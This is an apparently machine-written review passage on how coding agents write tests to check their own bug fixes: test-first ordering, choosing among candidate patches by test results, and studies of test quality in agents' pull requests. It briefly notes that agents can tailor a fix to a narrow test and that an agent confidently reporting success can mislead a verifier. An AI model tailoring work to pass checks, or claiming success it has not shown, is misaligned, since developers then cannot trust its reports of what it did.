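Writing the test first prevents the agent from modelling it on a finished fix, but the agent can still tailor the fix to a narrow test. The test-first and test-last instructions both included refining the fix until the test passed, which is good advice only if the test is correct and strict enough.

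*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review, describes a controlled study of this risk on TDD-Bench Verified. After repeated refinement against generated tests, 64 of the 251 fixes that passed those tests in one model configuration failed the benchmark (25.5%), as did 71 of 198 in another (35.9%). According to the review, this is a concern about that refinement loop and doesn't prove that using tests to guide a fix always makes it worse.

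### A test phase with no access to the fix

CoHarden, the system from *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, has a first phase in which the agent must write a script called `reproduction.py` before it can edit the source code. Removing this phase lowered the share of tasks resolved from 69.4% to 62.4%, a drop of about 30 of the 433 tasks.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of order, because the phase has its own detailed prompt. The agent has to:

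- separate what the reporter observed, such as inputs, error messages and wrong values, from what the reporter believes about the cause or the correct behaviour
- reuse the observed inputs exactly
- confirm the expected value from an independent source, such as documentation, existing tests or a mathematical definition
- if it can't confirm a value, check something that any correct fix must preserve, for example that valid input causes no exception
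- trigger the bug the way a user would, through the program's public interface
- work out what the script would report on buggy code, on fixed code and after an unrelated crash.

For the median bug, the agent would call `median([1,2,3,4])` and confirm from the definition of a median that the answer should be 2.5. The same advice could improve a test that an agent writes after the fix.

On its own, the first phase led to more fail-to-pass tests but about the same number of resolved tasks. It raised the number of resolved tasks only when combined with the later hardening loop, which challenges the test with altered versions of the fix. One likely reason is that the loop starts from the first test and goes back to it whenever a revision has made the test too weak, so a misreading in that first test is hard to correct later.

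### Test-driven instructions in the prompt

A developer can ask an ordinary agent to write the test before the fix. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) tried this with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small open model, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The model resolved 31 tasks with the test-driven instructions and 31 without them. With the instructions, it produced fewer patches (75 instead of 86), but these broke a larger share of the existing tests that should have kept passing (9.94% instead of 6.08%).

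Alonso and colleagues call this a paradox. They suggest that the long instructions used up context that the small model needed for the code, and that the agent attempted more ambitious changes. But the increase comes from a handful of patches. With the instructions, five patches each broke every existing test checked for their task, and four of them account for 683 of the 799 failures. Without the instructions, three patches did this, and two of them account for 402 of the 562 failures. Excluding those six patches, the agent broke 116 tests with the instructions and 160 without. The share of patches that broke at least one test was similar, at 33% with the instructions and 30% without. The experiment gives no sign that the instructions helped this model, and only weak evidence that they harmed it.

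A list of the existing tests related to each source file seemed more useful. When the agent had this list as well as the instructions, it broke 1.82% of the existing tests and resolved 29 tasks. It broke fewer tests partly because it submitted no patch for at least four of the five tasks where the instructions alone had led to complete failure.

It is also unclear how closely the agent followed the instructions. Alonso and colleagues do not report how often it ran the test and observed a failure caused by the missing behaviour. The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes doing this from only declaring a test-first procedure.

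Mohsin and colleagues wrote stricter instructions. The agent had to derive each assertion from the issue, never from the code's current output, and confirm that the test failed for the right reason and not because of an import error. It could then write only enough code to make the test pass. This was one of eight approaches they tried with a version of Qwen3-Coder, and they do not report its score separately.

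Of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 61.0% were resolved by at least one of the eight approaches. When the same model made eight ordinary attempts at each task, at least one attempt was correct for 49.1% of the tasks in one part of the benchmark and 46.7% in the rest. The settings were not identical, but the difference suggests that different approaches succeed on different bugs. Test-driven development may therefore be more useful as one of several approaches to try than as a fixed rule.

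In another of their experiments, a search program tried up to eight combinations of a place to edit and a way to repair the bug. It resolved 52.8% of the tasks when it ran the agent's reproduction test both with and without the patch, but only 47.4% when it ran the test on the patched code alone. The program used the results to decide where to search and when to stop, so this gain may not carry over to a single run. Running the test on the unpatched code is one benefit of writing the test first, but an agent that writes the fix first can get it too if a scaffold removes the patch, runs the test and restores the patch.

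### What the order changes

The next table compares how a test-first step affects fixes with how it affects tests. Each arrow points from the result without that step to the result with it.

| Experiment | Right fixes | Tests that work on the developers' fix |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, test last → test first | 18% → 17% of runs | 44% → 53% of candidate tests |
| *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, no hardening loop | 61.4% → 61.0% of tasks | 72.7% → 82.6% of tasks |
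| *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, with hardening loop | 62.4% → 69.4% of tasks | 70.2% → 78.9% of tasks |
| Alonso and colleagues, no instructions → test-driven instructions | 31% → 31% of tasks | not reported |

Writing the test first hardly changed the number of correct fixes in three of the four comparisons. The exception was the comparison in which the scaffold then used the test to challenge the fix. In the two studies that measured the tests, more of the test-first agent's tests worked on the developers' fix, but that agent also had extra guidance or an extra check. Writing the test first therefore seems to give a developer somewhat better evidence about a fix, but it doesn't necessarily improve the fix itself.

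This advantage persists even when the bug report is vague. Konstantinou and colleagues had models write tests for short Python tasks from deliberately weakened descriptions, without showing them any code. On average, these tests detected 10.6 to 14.0 percentage points more faults than tests based on the full description and a faulty solution. In that experiment the code was always wrong and the models always wrote the tests in a new conversation, so the benefit within an agent's run is probably smaller.

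The best order may also depend on how often the agent fixes the bug correctly. In Cheng and colleagues' study, more than four fifths of runs ended without a correct fix, so it was valuable to avoid copying the fix's mistakes into the test. An agent that fixes most bugs correctly would benefit more often from seeing its finished fix when it writes the test, so writing the test last might leave more good regression tests in the project. Cheng and colleagues used only Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they caution that newer models could change their findings about order.

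## Using an agent's own tests to choose between fixes

A single run of an agent often ends with a wrong fix, but a developer can start several runs on the same bug and choose among the results. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained an open model that fixed 34.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified in one run. When it made 26 attempts at each task, at least one attempt was right for 64.4% of the tasks. A new bug has no hidden tests to identify the right attempt, so the agent's own tests are the obvious substitute.

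The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Produce several candidate fixes.
2. Produce one or more tests from the bug report, and drop those that pass on the old code.
3. Run every remaining test on every fix.
4. Discard the fixes that fail a test, or rank the fixes by how many tests they pass.
5. If several fixes are still level, pick the most common one or break the tie in some other way.

### From CodeT to Agentless

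*CodeT* (2022) describes an early version of this approach, in which a model writes both the solutions and the tests for short programming tasks. According to *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026), which reimplements it, CodeT runs every solution on every test and groups the solutions that pass exactly the same tests. It then scores each group by the tests it passes and the number of solutions in it, and picks a solution from the highest-scoring group.

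Suppose six of ten solutions to the median task return 2.5 for `[1,2,3,4]` and four return 2. The model has also written three assertions that expect 2.5 and two that expect 2. The correct group wins because it contains more solutions and passes more assertions. If the model made the rounding mistake more than half the time in both its solutions and its assertions, the incorrect group would win for the same reasons.

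*Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes how Agentless applies the idea to real bugs, choosing among 40 candidate fixes. Agentless runs the project's existing tests on the old code, takes those that pass, and asks a model to remove any that are unsuitable for checking the fix. It keeps the candidates that fail the fewest of the remaining tests. Among those candidates, it prefers the ones that pass its reproduction test, and it settles ties by majority vote.

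### Keeping wrong fixes and discarding right ones

Choosing between fixes this way can keep a wrong fix or discard a right one. *Precision* is the share of kept fixes that are right, and *recall* is the share of right fixes that are kept. The next table shows how different tests affect the choice between the wrong median fix, which uses `//`, and the right one, which uses `/`.

| Test | Wrong fix | Right fix | Used as a filter | Used in a ranking |
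|---|---|---|---|---|
| `median([1,2,3]) == 2` | pass | pass | keeps both | no effect |
| `median([1,2,3,4]) != 3` | pass | pass | keeps both | no effect |
| `median([1,2,3,4]) == 2` | pass | fail | keeps only the wrong fix | favours the wrong fix |
| `median([1,2,3,4]) == 2.5` | fail | pass | keeps only the right fix | favours the right fix |
| a test with a misspelled import | fail | fail | discards both | no effect |

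Lax tests and tests that never trigger the bug let wrong fixes through. Broken tests reject correct fixes. Tests that check for an internal detail of one fix also reject correct fixes that lack it. The candidate-specific test `== 2` lets wrong fixes through and also rejects correct ones. Running the tests on the old code first would remove only the test in the first row.

Ranking fixes by their test results works better than filtering them when some tests are broken, because a broken test lowers every fix's score equally. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out that when fixes must pass every test, adding tests can only shrink the set of accepted fixes. A test added to catch another wrong fix may therefore also reject a right one.

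### What a filter keeps

In 2024, Mündler and colleagues had SWE-agent write fixes and tests, and kept a fix only if none of the generated tests failed on it. Precision more than doubled, to 47.8%, but recall was only 20%, so this filter rejected four out of five correct fixes. They don't report counts, but if the experiment used the same 276 tasks, of which SWE-agent resolved 50, the filter kept about 21 fixes, 10 of them correct, and rejected the other 40 correct ones. Low recall is to be expected, since most of SWE-agent's tests that failed on the old code also failed on the gold fix.

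Cheng and colleagues measured the same trade-off on their 2,400 free-order runs at Google. The table scales their results to 1,000 patches.

| Requirement for keeping a patch | Precision | Recall | Patches kept | Right fixes among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 18% | 100% | 1,000 | 180 |
| it includes a test | 24% | 58% | about 435 | 104 |
| its test fails on the old code and passes on this fix | 44% | 41% | about 168 | 74 |
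| its test fails on the old code and passes on the developers' fix | 77% | 36% | about 84 | 65 |

Checking the last requirement depends on having the developers' fix, so the result is only a rough estimate of how useful the filter would be if all the agent's tests were valid.

The third requirement is the strictest that a program can check by itself. It removes 726 of the 820 wrong fixes (89%), but wrong fixes are so common here that they still make up 94 of the 168 patches it keeps. Some of these 94 come with a lax test, and others with a test that repeats the fix's mistake.

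The same filter would be much more precise with a more capable agent. If 600 of the 1,000 fixes were right and the filter worked at the same rates, it would keep 246 right fixes and 46 wrong ones, a precision of 84%. The TDD-Bench Verified study in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* is consistent with this. Before any refinement, 78% of the Agentless fixes that passed e-Otter++ tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet also passed the hidden tests (179 of 229), compared with 67% with GPT-4o (118 of 176).

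The third requirement discards 106 of the Google agent's correct fixes. About 76 of them came without any test, often because the agent had deleted it. The other 30 or so had a test that did not go from failing to passing.

The presence of a test is a weak sign that a patch is right, and how weak depends on the agent's instructions. When the agent had to write the test first, patches with a test were right slightly less often than patches without one (16% versus 19%). Some of those runs may have used up their steps on the test and never finished the fix. Asking a model to judge whether the test's failure matched the bug report raised the precision of the third requirement only from 44% to 45%.

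Good tests and correct fixes are both more common for easy bugs. This also raises the filter's precision, but it doesn't help in choosing among 20 fixes for the same bug.

### Choosing one patch to show a developer

Google's agent, Passerine, sends developers at most one patch per bug. Automatic reviewers first reject patches that don't build, that fail a test, or whose own test passes on the unfixed code. The original selector then groups patches that are identical apart from names and spacing and takes one from the largest group. In a tie, it takes the shortest patch.

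Choosing the largest group of identical patches puts patches with tests at a disadvantage, because separate runs write the same fix more often than the same test. Suppose eight patches contain the right median fix, five with five different tests and three with no test. Another four contain the wrong `//` fix and no test. Those four form the largest identical group, so the selector picks the wrong fix even though twice as many runs found the right one.

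Cheng and colleagues compared the original with three alternatives:

- The *dual-level* selector ignores the text of the tests and groups patches by their fix and by whether they have a test. In the example, it picks one of the five right patches with tests. If only three of the eight had tests, it would pick a right patch without one.
- The *ranked* selector groups patches by their fix alone and then prefers a patch with a test within the largest group.
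- The *reject-no-test* selector discards all patches without tests and otherwise works like the original.

| Selector | Selected patches with a right fix | Fixable bugs for which it selects a right fix | Selected patches with a right fix and a fail-to-pass test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 81% | 8% |
| Dual-level | 32% | 79% | 10% |
| Ranked | 31% | 76% | 16% |
| Reject-no-test | 32% | 54% | 24% |

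Cheng and colleagues favour the ranked selector, which doubled the share of selected patches that had both a correct fix and a fail-to-pass test. But it missed a few more of the fixable bugs, meaning those for which at least one of the 20 runs produced a correct fix. Requiring a test further raised the share of patches with both, but lost the correct fix for nearly half of the fixable bugs.

The first column barely changes. Preferring patches with tests gave developers more useful tests to review but did not make the fix more likely to be right.

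### What the project's existing tests add

If an agent misreads the bug report, the mistake can't affect the project's existing tests, because the agent didn't write them. But these tests usually pass on the buggy version too, so a patch that changes nothing would usually pass them all. They are useful for catching fixes that break something else.

Running all of a project's tests is slow. The projects in SWE-bench Lite and Verified have roughly 9,000 to 12,000 tests on average, and a full run takes about 24 minutes. An unrelated flaky test can also fail and make a good fix look wrong. Chen, Ahmed and colleagues therefore built TestPrune, which selects a few relevant tests. A model names the functions that probably contain the bug and ten test files that may cover them. A program then records which lines of those functions each test runs, and repeatedly adds the test that covers the most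 lines not yet covered. This selects about nine tests per bug, which take 52 seconds to run.

To see what this adds, the researchers kept Agentless's candidate fixes and changed only the tests for choosing among them. The table shows how many of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks Agentless resolved with each set of tests.

| Existing tests | Reproduction tests | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
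| Agentless's selection | Agentless's | 254 | 194 |
| TestPrune's selection | Agentless's | 260 | 202 |
| TestPrune's selection | Otter's | 268 | 204 |
| TestPrune's selection | both | 278 | 219 |

Choosing existing tests better added 6 and 8 resolved tasks. Adding Otter's reproduction tests, up to six per bug, gained another 18 and 17. With several reproduction tests, the choice of fix no longer depends on a single test that may be wrong. In one Django task, Agentless's own test did not reproduce the bug, but one of Otter's did and led to the right fix. Adding the new tests also lost some tasks that Agentless had resolved without them, mostly because several fixes passed the same tests and the majority vote selected a wrong one.

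The researchers also let two agents run TestPrune's tests while they were still working on a fix. With the tests, SWE-agent resolved 186 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, up from 170, and Trae Agent resolved 351 in SWE-bench Verified, up from 325. However, SWE-agent failed on 8 tasks it had resolved without the tests, and Trae Agent failed on 17, mainly because the selected tests missed the faulty behaviour and the agent stopped looking once they passed.

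### Tests that give every fix the same result

A test can help choose between two fixes only if one passes it and the other fails. Jain and colleagues trained a separate agent to write ten varied tests per script. Their selector keeps the fixes that do best on the existing tests, then picks the one that passes the most generated tests. Given 26 fixes per task, it chose a correct one for 43.7% of tasks. That is 9 percentage points more than a single run, but a perfect selector would have reached 64.4%.

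On most tasks, fewer than 20% of the generated tests distinguished the top-ranked correct fixes from the wrong ones. Many tests passed on the buggy code, and many others failed even on the correct fix, mainly because of errors in the test. Jain and colleagues also looked for *toxic* tests, which pass on wrong fixes and fail on correct ones, as `== 2` does. These were rare overall, but they made up as much as 10% of the tests on a small share of tasks. Tests from the trained agent, Agentless and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all showed a similar pattern.

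A *learned verifier* avoids most ties. It is a model trained on right and wrong runs to estimate, without running anything, how likely a fix is to be right. On its own, it chose a right fix for 42.8% of tasks. The rate fell to 37.6% when Jain and colleagues gave it only the patch. It had relied heavily on the agent's account of its work, so an agent that confidently reports success can mislead it.

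Combining the verifier with tests worked better than using either alone. The combined selector takes the fixes that the verifier rates highest, ranks them by the tests they pass, and uses the verifier's score to break ties. It chose a correct fix for 51.0% of tasks. The generated tests contributed 3.6 points of that, since the rate was 47.4% with only the verifier and the project's existing tests. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) also used learned verifiers, to choose among 32 runs per task. The verifiers raised the resolve rate of a model of similar size by 4.5%, which again fell well short of perfect selection.

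### Results with newer models

*TEX* (Gokul, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) uses test results to revise fixes as well as to choose between them. Four copies of Claude Sonnet 4 each write a fix and a test, and a program runs all four tests on all four fixes. Each copy then receives the results for its own test and fix, and revises both. A test that fails on every fix is probably too strict, and a fix that fails most of the tests is probably wrong.

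After three rounds, the share of right fixes had risen only from 57.8% to 59.8%, at about twelve times the cost of a single agent, although at least one of the four original fixes was right for 68.4% of the tasks. The tests improved more, from 77.4% for a single agent to 86.4% on SWT-bench Verified. For each bug, the system submitted the test that failed on the old code and passed on the most fixes. Gokul and colleagues warn that comparing results can't correct a problem that all the copies miss. If three of the four fixes used `//`, for example, the system would choose the test `== 2` over `== 2.5`.

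Stronger models still make both kinds of error. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran generated tests on 82,579 fixes that coding agents had written for 619 tasks. About a third of the fixes were correct according to each benchmark's official tests.

| Model | Wrong fixes rejected | Right fixes accepted | Tasks with fail-to-pass tests | Tasks with every verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
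| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 59.3% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 65.1% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 68.2% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.2% | 40.6% | 33.1% | 6.0% |

The last column is a very strict standard, since a task has about 133 fixes on average and one wrong verdict fails it. The first two columns are more relevant to everyday use. These models' tests catch most wrong fixes but also reject a third or more of the right ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced, rejecting 74.1% of wrong fixes and accepting 76.5% of right ones.

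The better balance depends on how many fixes there are to choose from. Given 500 right and 500 wrong fixes, tests like those from GPT-5.6-sol would keep about 251 right and at most 57 wrong ones. A developer with 20 fixes for one bug can lose half of the right ones without harm, as long as one remains. A developer with a single right fix is left with no solution if the tests reject it.

A high rejection rate can also mean that the tests reject nearly every fix, right or wrong. On tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the tests from GPT-5.6-sol rejected 96.8% of wrong fixes but accepted only 34.3% of right ones. On SWE-bench Multilingual, its tests rejected 82.6% of wrong fixes and accepted 79.2% of right ones. Lu and colleagues had removed the tasks that every test generator found easy, so the tests may do better on ordinary bugs.

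One fail-to-pass test, written by GPT-5.6-sol, made both errors. It was for a bug that stopped the web server Caddy from starting when a setting called `default_bind` listed several addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but this test did not, so it accepted a fix that they reject. It also required an error when the setting was empty, which the official tests do not require, so it rejected a fix that they accept. The bug report mentions neither requirement, so some of the errors in the table are disagreements about unspecified behaviour.

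Training can reduce both errors. Lu and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B, on examples of test writing. The first version's examples were selected because their tests were fail-to-pass, and the second's because their tests judged many fixes correctly. With the same amount of training data, the second version rejected more wrong fixes (64.4% compared with 59.0%) and accepted more right ones (50.3% compared with 44.0%). It also fixed slightly more of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified (70.2% compared with 69.5%), but that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

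## Regression tests in agents' pull requests

On real projects, agents submit their fixes in pull requests. If the developers merge a pull request, its tests stay in the project as regression tests, unlike the temporary test files that Chen and colleagues studied in benchmark runs.

Most research on these tests uses AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. AIDev contains 932,791 pull requests from OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, according to *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026). Researchers usually study a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 of the more popular repositories. This subset covers December 2024 to July 2025, and Codex opened about 65% of its pull requests, so figures that combine all the agents mostly describe Codex in mid-2025.

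Most of these studies count test files, search test code for assertions, or measure coverage. They do not run an agent's new test on the code from before the fix, so they do not show whether the test is fail-to-pass. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (Leith, 2026) is an exception. It ran tests on the old code, though mainly in one project.

### How often agents include tests

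Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, counted the pull requests in the AIDev subset that add or modify at least one test file. These made up 31% of pull requests in January 2025 and 52% in July. The mix of agents also changed, because Codex joined the dataset in May and opened more than two thirds of the July pull requests. But the share of Codex's own pull requests that add or modify tests also rose, from 31% to 58% in two months, while Devin's stayed at about a third.

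The next table shows how often bug fixes came with a test change, but its last two columns cover closed pull requests of every kind.

| Agent | Bug fixes with a test change | Merged, without tests | Merged, with tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 45% | 70.6% | 72.1% |
| Codex | 36% | 86.2% | 85.2% |
| Copilot | 46% | 53.8% | 56.8% |
| Cursor | 27% | 75.6% | 71.6% |
| Devin | 40% | 60.6% | 44.1% |

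More than half of each agent's bug fixes had no test change, although developers such as Google's reviewers want a test with each fix. People often leave out tests too. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, cite an older study of 61 Java projects, in half of which fewer than a quarter of the bug-fixing commits touched a test. (A *commit* is one saved set of changes, and a pull request may contain several.)

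Including tests made little difference to whether a project merged the pull request, except for Devin, whose pull requests with tests were merged less often. Their size may explain the lower rate, since they had a median of 335 changed lines, compared with 78 for those without tests. Merging is also a weak sign of quality. Half of Codex's closed pull requests were open for less than about two minutes, which is too short for a careful review.

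In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied fixes that agents claimed would make slow code faster. Agents changed tests in 37% of 1,262 such fixes, and projects were no more likely to accept those fixes than the rest. Qi and colleagues then ran 30 merged fixes that included test changes. Eighteen delivered the claimed speed-up, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made the code slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs that no test covered. An ordinary regression test does little to check a speed-up, because the code should return the same result before and after the fix.

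### Comparing agents and people in the same project

Agents and people often work on different projects, and this can distort a comparison of their tests. The invented numbers below show how.

| | Agents' pull requests with tests | People's pull requests with tests |
|---|---|---|
| Project A, where tests are rare | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Project B, where tests are common | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
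| Both projects together | 50 of 100 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

In each of the two projects, agents include tests in their pull requests more often than people do. But when the projects are combined, agents include tests less often, because most of the agents' pull requests went to the project where tests are rare.

Milanese and colleagues found the same effect in real data. They collected 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java repositories merged between January 2025 and April 2026. In 18,375 of these, branch names, labels or author names showed that an agent had taken part, and the rest had no such traces. When the researchers pooled all repositories, the two groups changed test code about equally often, at 60.1% with agents and 59.4% without. When they compared pull requests of the same size within the same repository, 55.0% of those with agents changed tests in a typical repository, compared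 with 45.8% of the others.

In pull requests that changed both tests and other code, tests' share of the changed lines was 5.8 percentage points higher with agents than without when compared within the same repository. Pooling all repositories reversed the result, with tests making up 51.7% of the changed lines with agents and 52.7% without. Projects also differed widely. Agents' pull requests changed tests more often in 272 of the repositories and less often in 114.

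Agents and people also changed tests differently. Compared with similar pull requests without agents, about 7 to 10 more in every 100 pull requests with agents added a new test, but 5 to 8 fewer modified an existing test and 1 to 4 fewer deleted one. Old tests may therefore go out of date while new ones accumulate. Milanese and colleagues mention a benchmark study in which three agents could repair failing tests, but did worst on tests that no longer checked the updated behaviour yet still passed, so that no failure alerted the agent to a problem.

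The comparison has some limits. Developers choose which tasks to give an agent and may edit its tests before merging, so the results describe agents and developers working together. Some of the 95,759 other pull requests may contain agents' work that left no traces. Most of the repositories are small, with a median of three stars, GitHub's measure of popularity.

### How much of an agent's change the tests run

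A test can detect a mistake in a line of code only if it runs that line. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) measured how many of the lines agents added were run by tests. They took merged pull requests from AIDev and ran each project's whole test suite on the finished code. If the agent had changed any tests, they undid those changes and ran the suite again. The difference in coverage between the two runs shows what the agent's own tests contributed.

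| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests measured | 213 | 1,664 |
| New lines that existing tests run | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| Pull requests that also change tests | 64 | 605 |
| Average coverage in these, without the agent's tests | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Average coverage in these, with the agent's tests | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Share of these in which the agent's tests raised coverage | 35.9% | 22.5% |

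Existing tests ran none of the new lines in 64.8% of the Python pull requests. The agents' tests raised coverage of the new lines by an average of 15.6 percentage points in Java and 9.6 in Python, but most of the gain came from a minority of pull requests. Among the pull requests without a gain, 42.2% in Java already had full coverage, compared with only 8% in Python. About three quarters of the Python pull requests without a gain added new tests that still missed the agent's new lines.

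Coverage rose less for bug fixes than for new features. For bug fixes, it rose from 74.8% to 79.7% in Java and from 36.4% to 42.9% in Python, though the Java figures come from only 29 pull requests. Tests most often missed error-handling code. In Python, 81% of the new lines in blocks that catch errors were never run by any test. In Java the share was 86%, but of only 43 lines.

A good regression test can add little or no coverage. Suppose a project already has the test `median([1,3]) == 2`, and a bug fix changes `//` to `/` in the last line of the function. The old test already runs that line, so the new test `median([1,2,3,4]) == 2.5` adds no coverage, even though only the new test detects the bug. A test that calls a new function and checks nothing, however, can raise coverage a lot. Dipongkor and colleagues ran the agents' tests only on the finished code, so their results don't show which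 tests would have failed before the fix.

Milanese and colleagues measured coverage in 95 of their Java repositories. Among pull requests that changed both tests and other code, tests ran 51.3% of the new lines when an agent had taken part and 48.1% when none had, a difference that could be due to chance. The only clear difference was among pull requests that changed only tests. Tests from those with agents covered 44.5% of the code in the Java classes they ran, compared with 55.6% for those without. Only 11 repositories had test-only pull requests from both groups, so this result needs confirmation.

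### Weak and missing checks

In *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026), Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim searched agents' test changes for assertions. For each pull request in the AIDev subset, they grouped the changes by test file, which gave 86,156 sets of changes. They called a set *strong* if it compared a result with a value, or checked for a particular error, type or content. They called it *weak* if it contained no assertion, or only checked that something exists, that a condition is true, that the code called a mock, or that the output matches a saved copy. By this standard, 80.2% of the sets were weak.

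That figure makes agents' tests look worse than they are. If an agent renames a variable in an existing test, the change contains no assertion and counts as weak, although the test may check its result carefully. New files are a fairer measure because the change is the whole file. The share of new files classed as strong ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The classification depends only on the form of the check, so `median([1,2,3,4]) == 2` would count as strong although the correct median is 2.5.

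Pull requests with several kinds of strong check were merged less often than those with only weak ones (59.7% compared with 72.6%), but they were also larger and went to more popular projects. After Banik and colleagues adjusted for these and other differences, the odds of merging were 1.28 times as high for pull requests with several kinds of strong check as for those with only weak ones.

*Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) analysed the text of whole Python test files from AIDev and comparable files written by people, and classified 85.37% of the agents' assertions as strong. This is compatible with the 80.2% figure, which counts sets of changes rather than assertions. If eight of ten sets of changes contained no assertion and the other two contained five exact comparisons each, 80% of the sets would be weak, but 100% of the assertions would be strong.

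People had a slightly higher share of strong assertions than agents in that study, at 88.1%. But the program could not classify 11.58% of the agents' assertions, compared with 1.46% of people's. If all the classified assertions that weren't strong were weak, about 3% of agents' assertions were weak, compared with about 10% of people's. Which group did better therefore depends on what the unclassified assertions check.

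Jhanglani and colleagues also looked for edge cases by counting the kinds of special value each file passed to a function, such as zero, an empty list or `None`, Python's "no value" object. Agents' files had 0.62 kinds on average, compared with 0.32 for people's. The count covers only a fixed list of values, so it would include a test of `median([])` but miss a test of `median([1,2,3,4])`, even though an even number of entries is what triggers the bug.

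To look for flakiness, the researchers counted code patterns that often make tests unreliable, such as fixed waits, random numbers, network connections and opening files. Agents' files averaged 0.41 of these patterns, compared with 0.30 for people's. The count is a warning sign rather than a measured failure rate, since a test that always opens the same small data file may be reliable. Longer files have more room for special values and risky patterns.

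Milanese and colleagues counted individual Java tests and found that 6.4% of new tests in pull requests with agents had no check of their own, compared with 10.6% in other pull requests. Part of the difference may arise because people often move checks into shared helper functions, and the researchers did not count those checks. Modified tests rarely lost all their checks, but they did so somewhat more often with agents (0.79% compared with 0.49%), mostly in a few projects.

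### Mocks

A *mock* is a stand-in for a real component during a test. If a program sends emails or fetches the weather from a web service, a test can replace that part with a mock that returns a fixed answer. The test then runs quickly and gives the same result each time, but it doesn't run the part that was replaced, so it can't catch a bug there.

Suppose the file `stats.py` contains the `median` function and another function, `report`, which calls `median` and returns a text such as "Median: 2.5". An agent might write this test:

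```python
from unittest.mock import patch
import stats

def test_report_even_list():
    with patch("stats.median", return_value=2.5):
        assert stats.report([1, 2, 3, 4]) == "Median: 2.5"
```

The `patch` line replaces `median` with a mock that always returns 2.5. The test has the right input, the right expected value and an exact comparison, but the real `median` never runs, so the test passes on the buggy version, the candidate fix with `//` and the gold fix.

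*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) analysed more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 TypeScript, JavaScript and Python repositories. Agents added or changed tests in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% of other commits. Among commits with test changes, 36% of those by agents added a mock, compared with 26% of the others. Hora and Robbes identified mocks by searching for names that contain words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake", and a manual check of 100 commits confirmed 94.

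The gap in mock use is smaller within the same repository. In 282 repositories with 10 to 49 commits by agents, the median share of test commits that added mocks was 27% for agents and 24% for others, a difference Hora and Robbes call negligible. In 179 repositories with more commits by agents, the shares were 36% for agents and 28% for others, a small difference. Larger commits also have more chances to include a mock. Milanese and colleagues compared individual Java tests of the same length and detected no difference in how often a test creates a mock, but their data don't rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

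None of these researchers checked whether the mocks were appropriate. Mocking a payment service is usually sensible, but a test that replaces the buggy function with a mock cannot detect that bug.

### Tests that researchers ran on the old code

Leith ran the check that the other studies leave out. He confirmed that each test passed in the version of the project where it first appeared, then restored the previous version of the program's code and ran the new test again. He did this for Extractor, a tool that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written from scratch, and for Django and the data library Pandas, two established Python projects with tests written by people.

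| Project | Test author | Tests | Failed on the old code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | Claude | 298 | 96.6% |
| Django | people | 350 | 97.7% |
| Pandas | people | 350 | 95.4% |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. Most of the tests that still passed on the old code had an assertion too loose to distinguish the old behaviour from the new. Claude had changed the rule for recognising a certain kind of data, but the example in one Extractor test satisfied both the old and new rules.

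These rates look much better than those of Xu and Wu, who found that 46.0% of comparable passing checks would also have passed on the buggy version, but the two studies count different things. Xu and Wu included every check an agent ran during its work, such as existing tests run to check that nothing had broken. Leith included only new tests that came with a code change, and left out tests meant to pass on both versions.

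Leith's method is also lenient in two ways. If a change adds a new function, its test fails on the old code simply because the function is missing, and Leith counts this as a success. In Extractor, the "fixed" code is Claude's own, so the 96.6% may include tests specific to Claude's fix and is not strictly a fail-to-pass rate.

To test whether the tests would catch other mistakes, Leith automatically made small changes to the lines that each commit had modified. Extractor's tests detected 53.2% of these small changes, Django's 48.0% and Pandas's 45.0%. So a single test often misses about half of such changes, whoever wrote it, though some of them affect behaviour that the test was never meant to check.

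Leith also tried a broader set of mutants on two large open-source projects to which Claude had contributed tests. The tests detected 44.8% of the mutants in Quay, which stores software packages called container images, and 58.8% in AWX, which automates the management of computer systems. Django's tests detected 50.0% and Pandas's 45.7%. A Quay maintainer told him that Claude had worked largely by itself but had been explicitly instructed to write tests. Agents without such instructions may do worse.

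### Why the studies disagree

Results for agents' tests range from "80.2% weak" to "no weaker than people's tests". Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of code and comparison group.

| Study | Languages | Agents' code | Comparison group | Result for agents' tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
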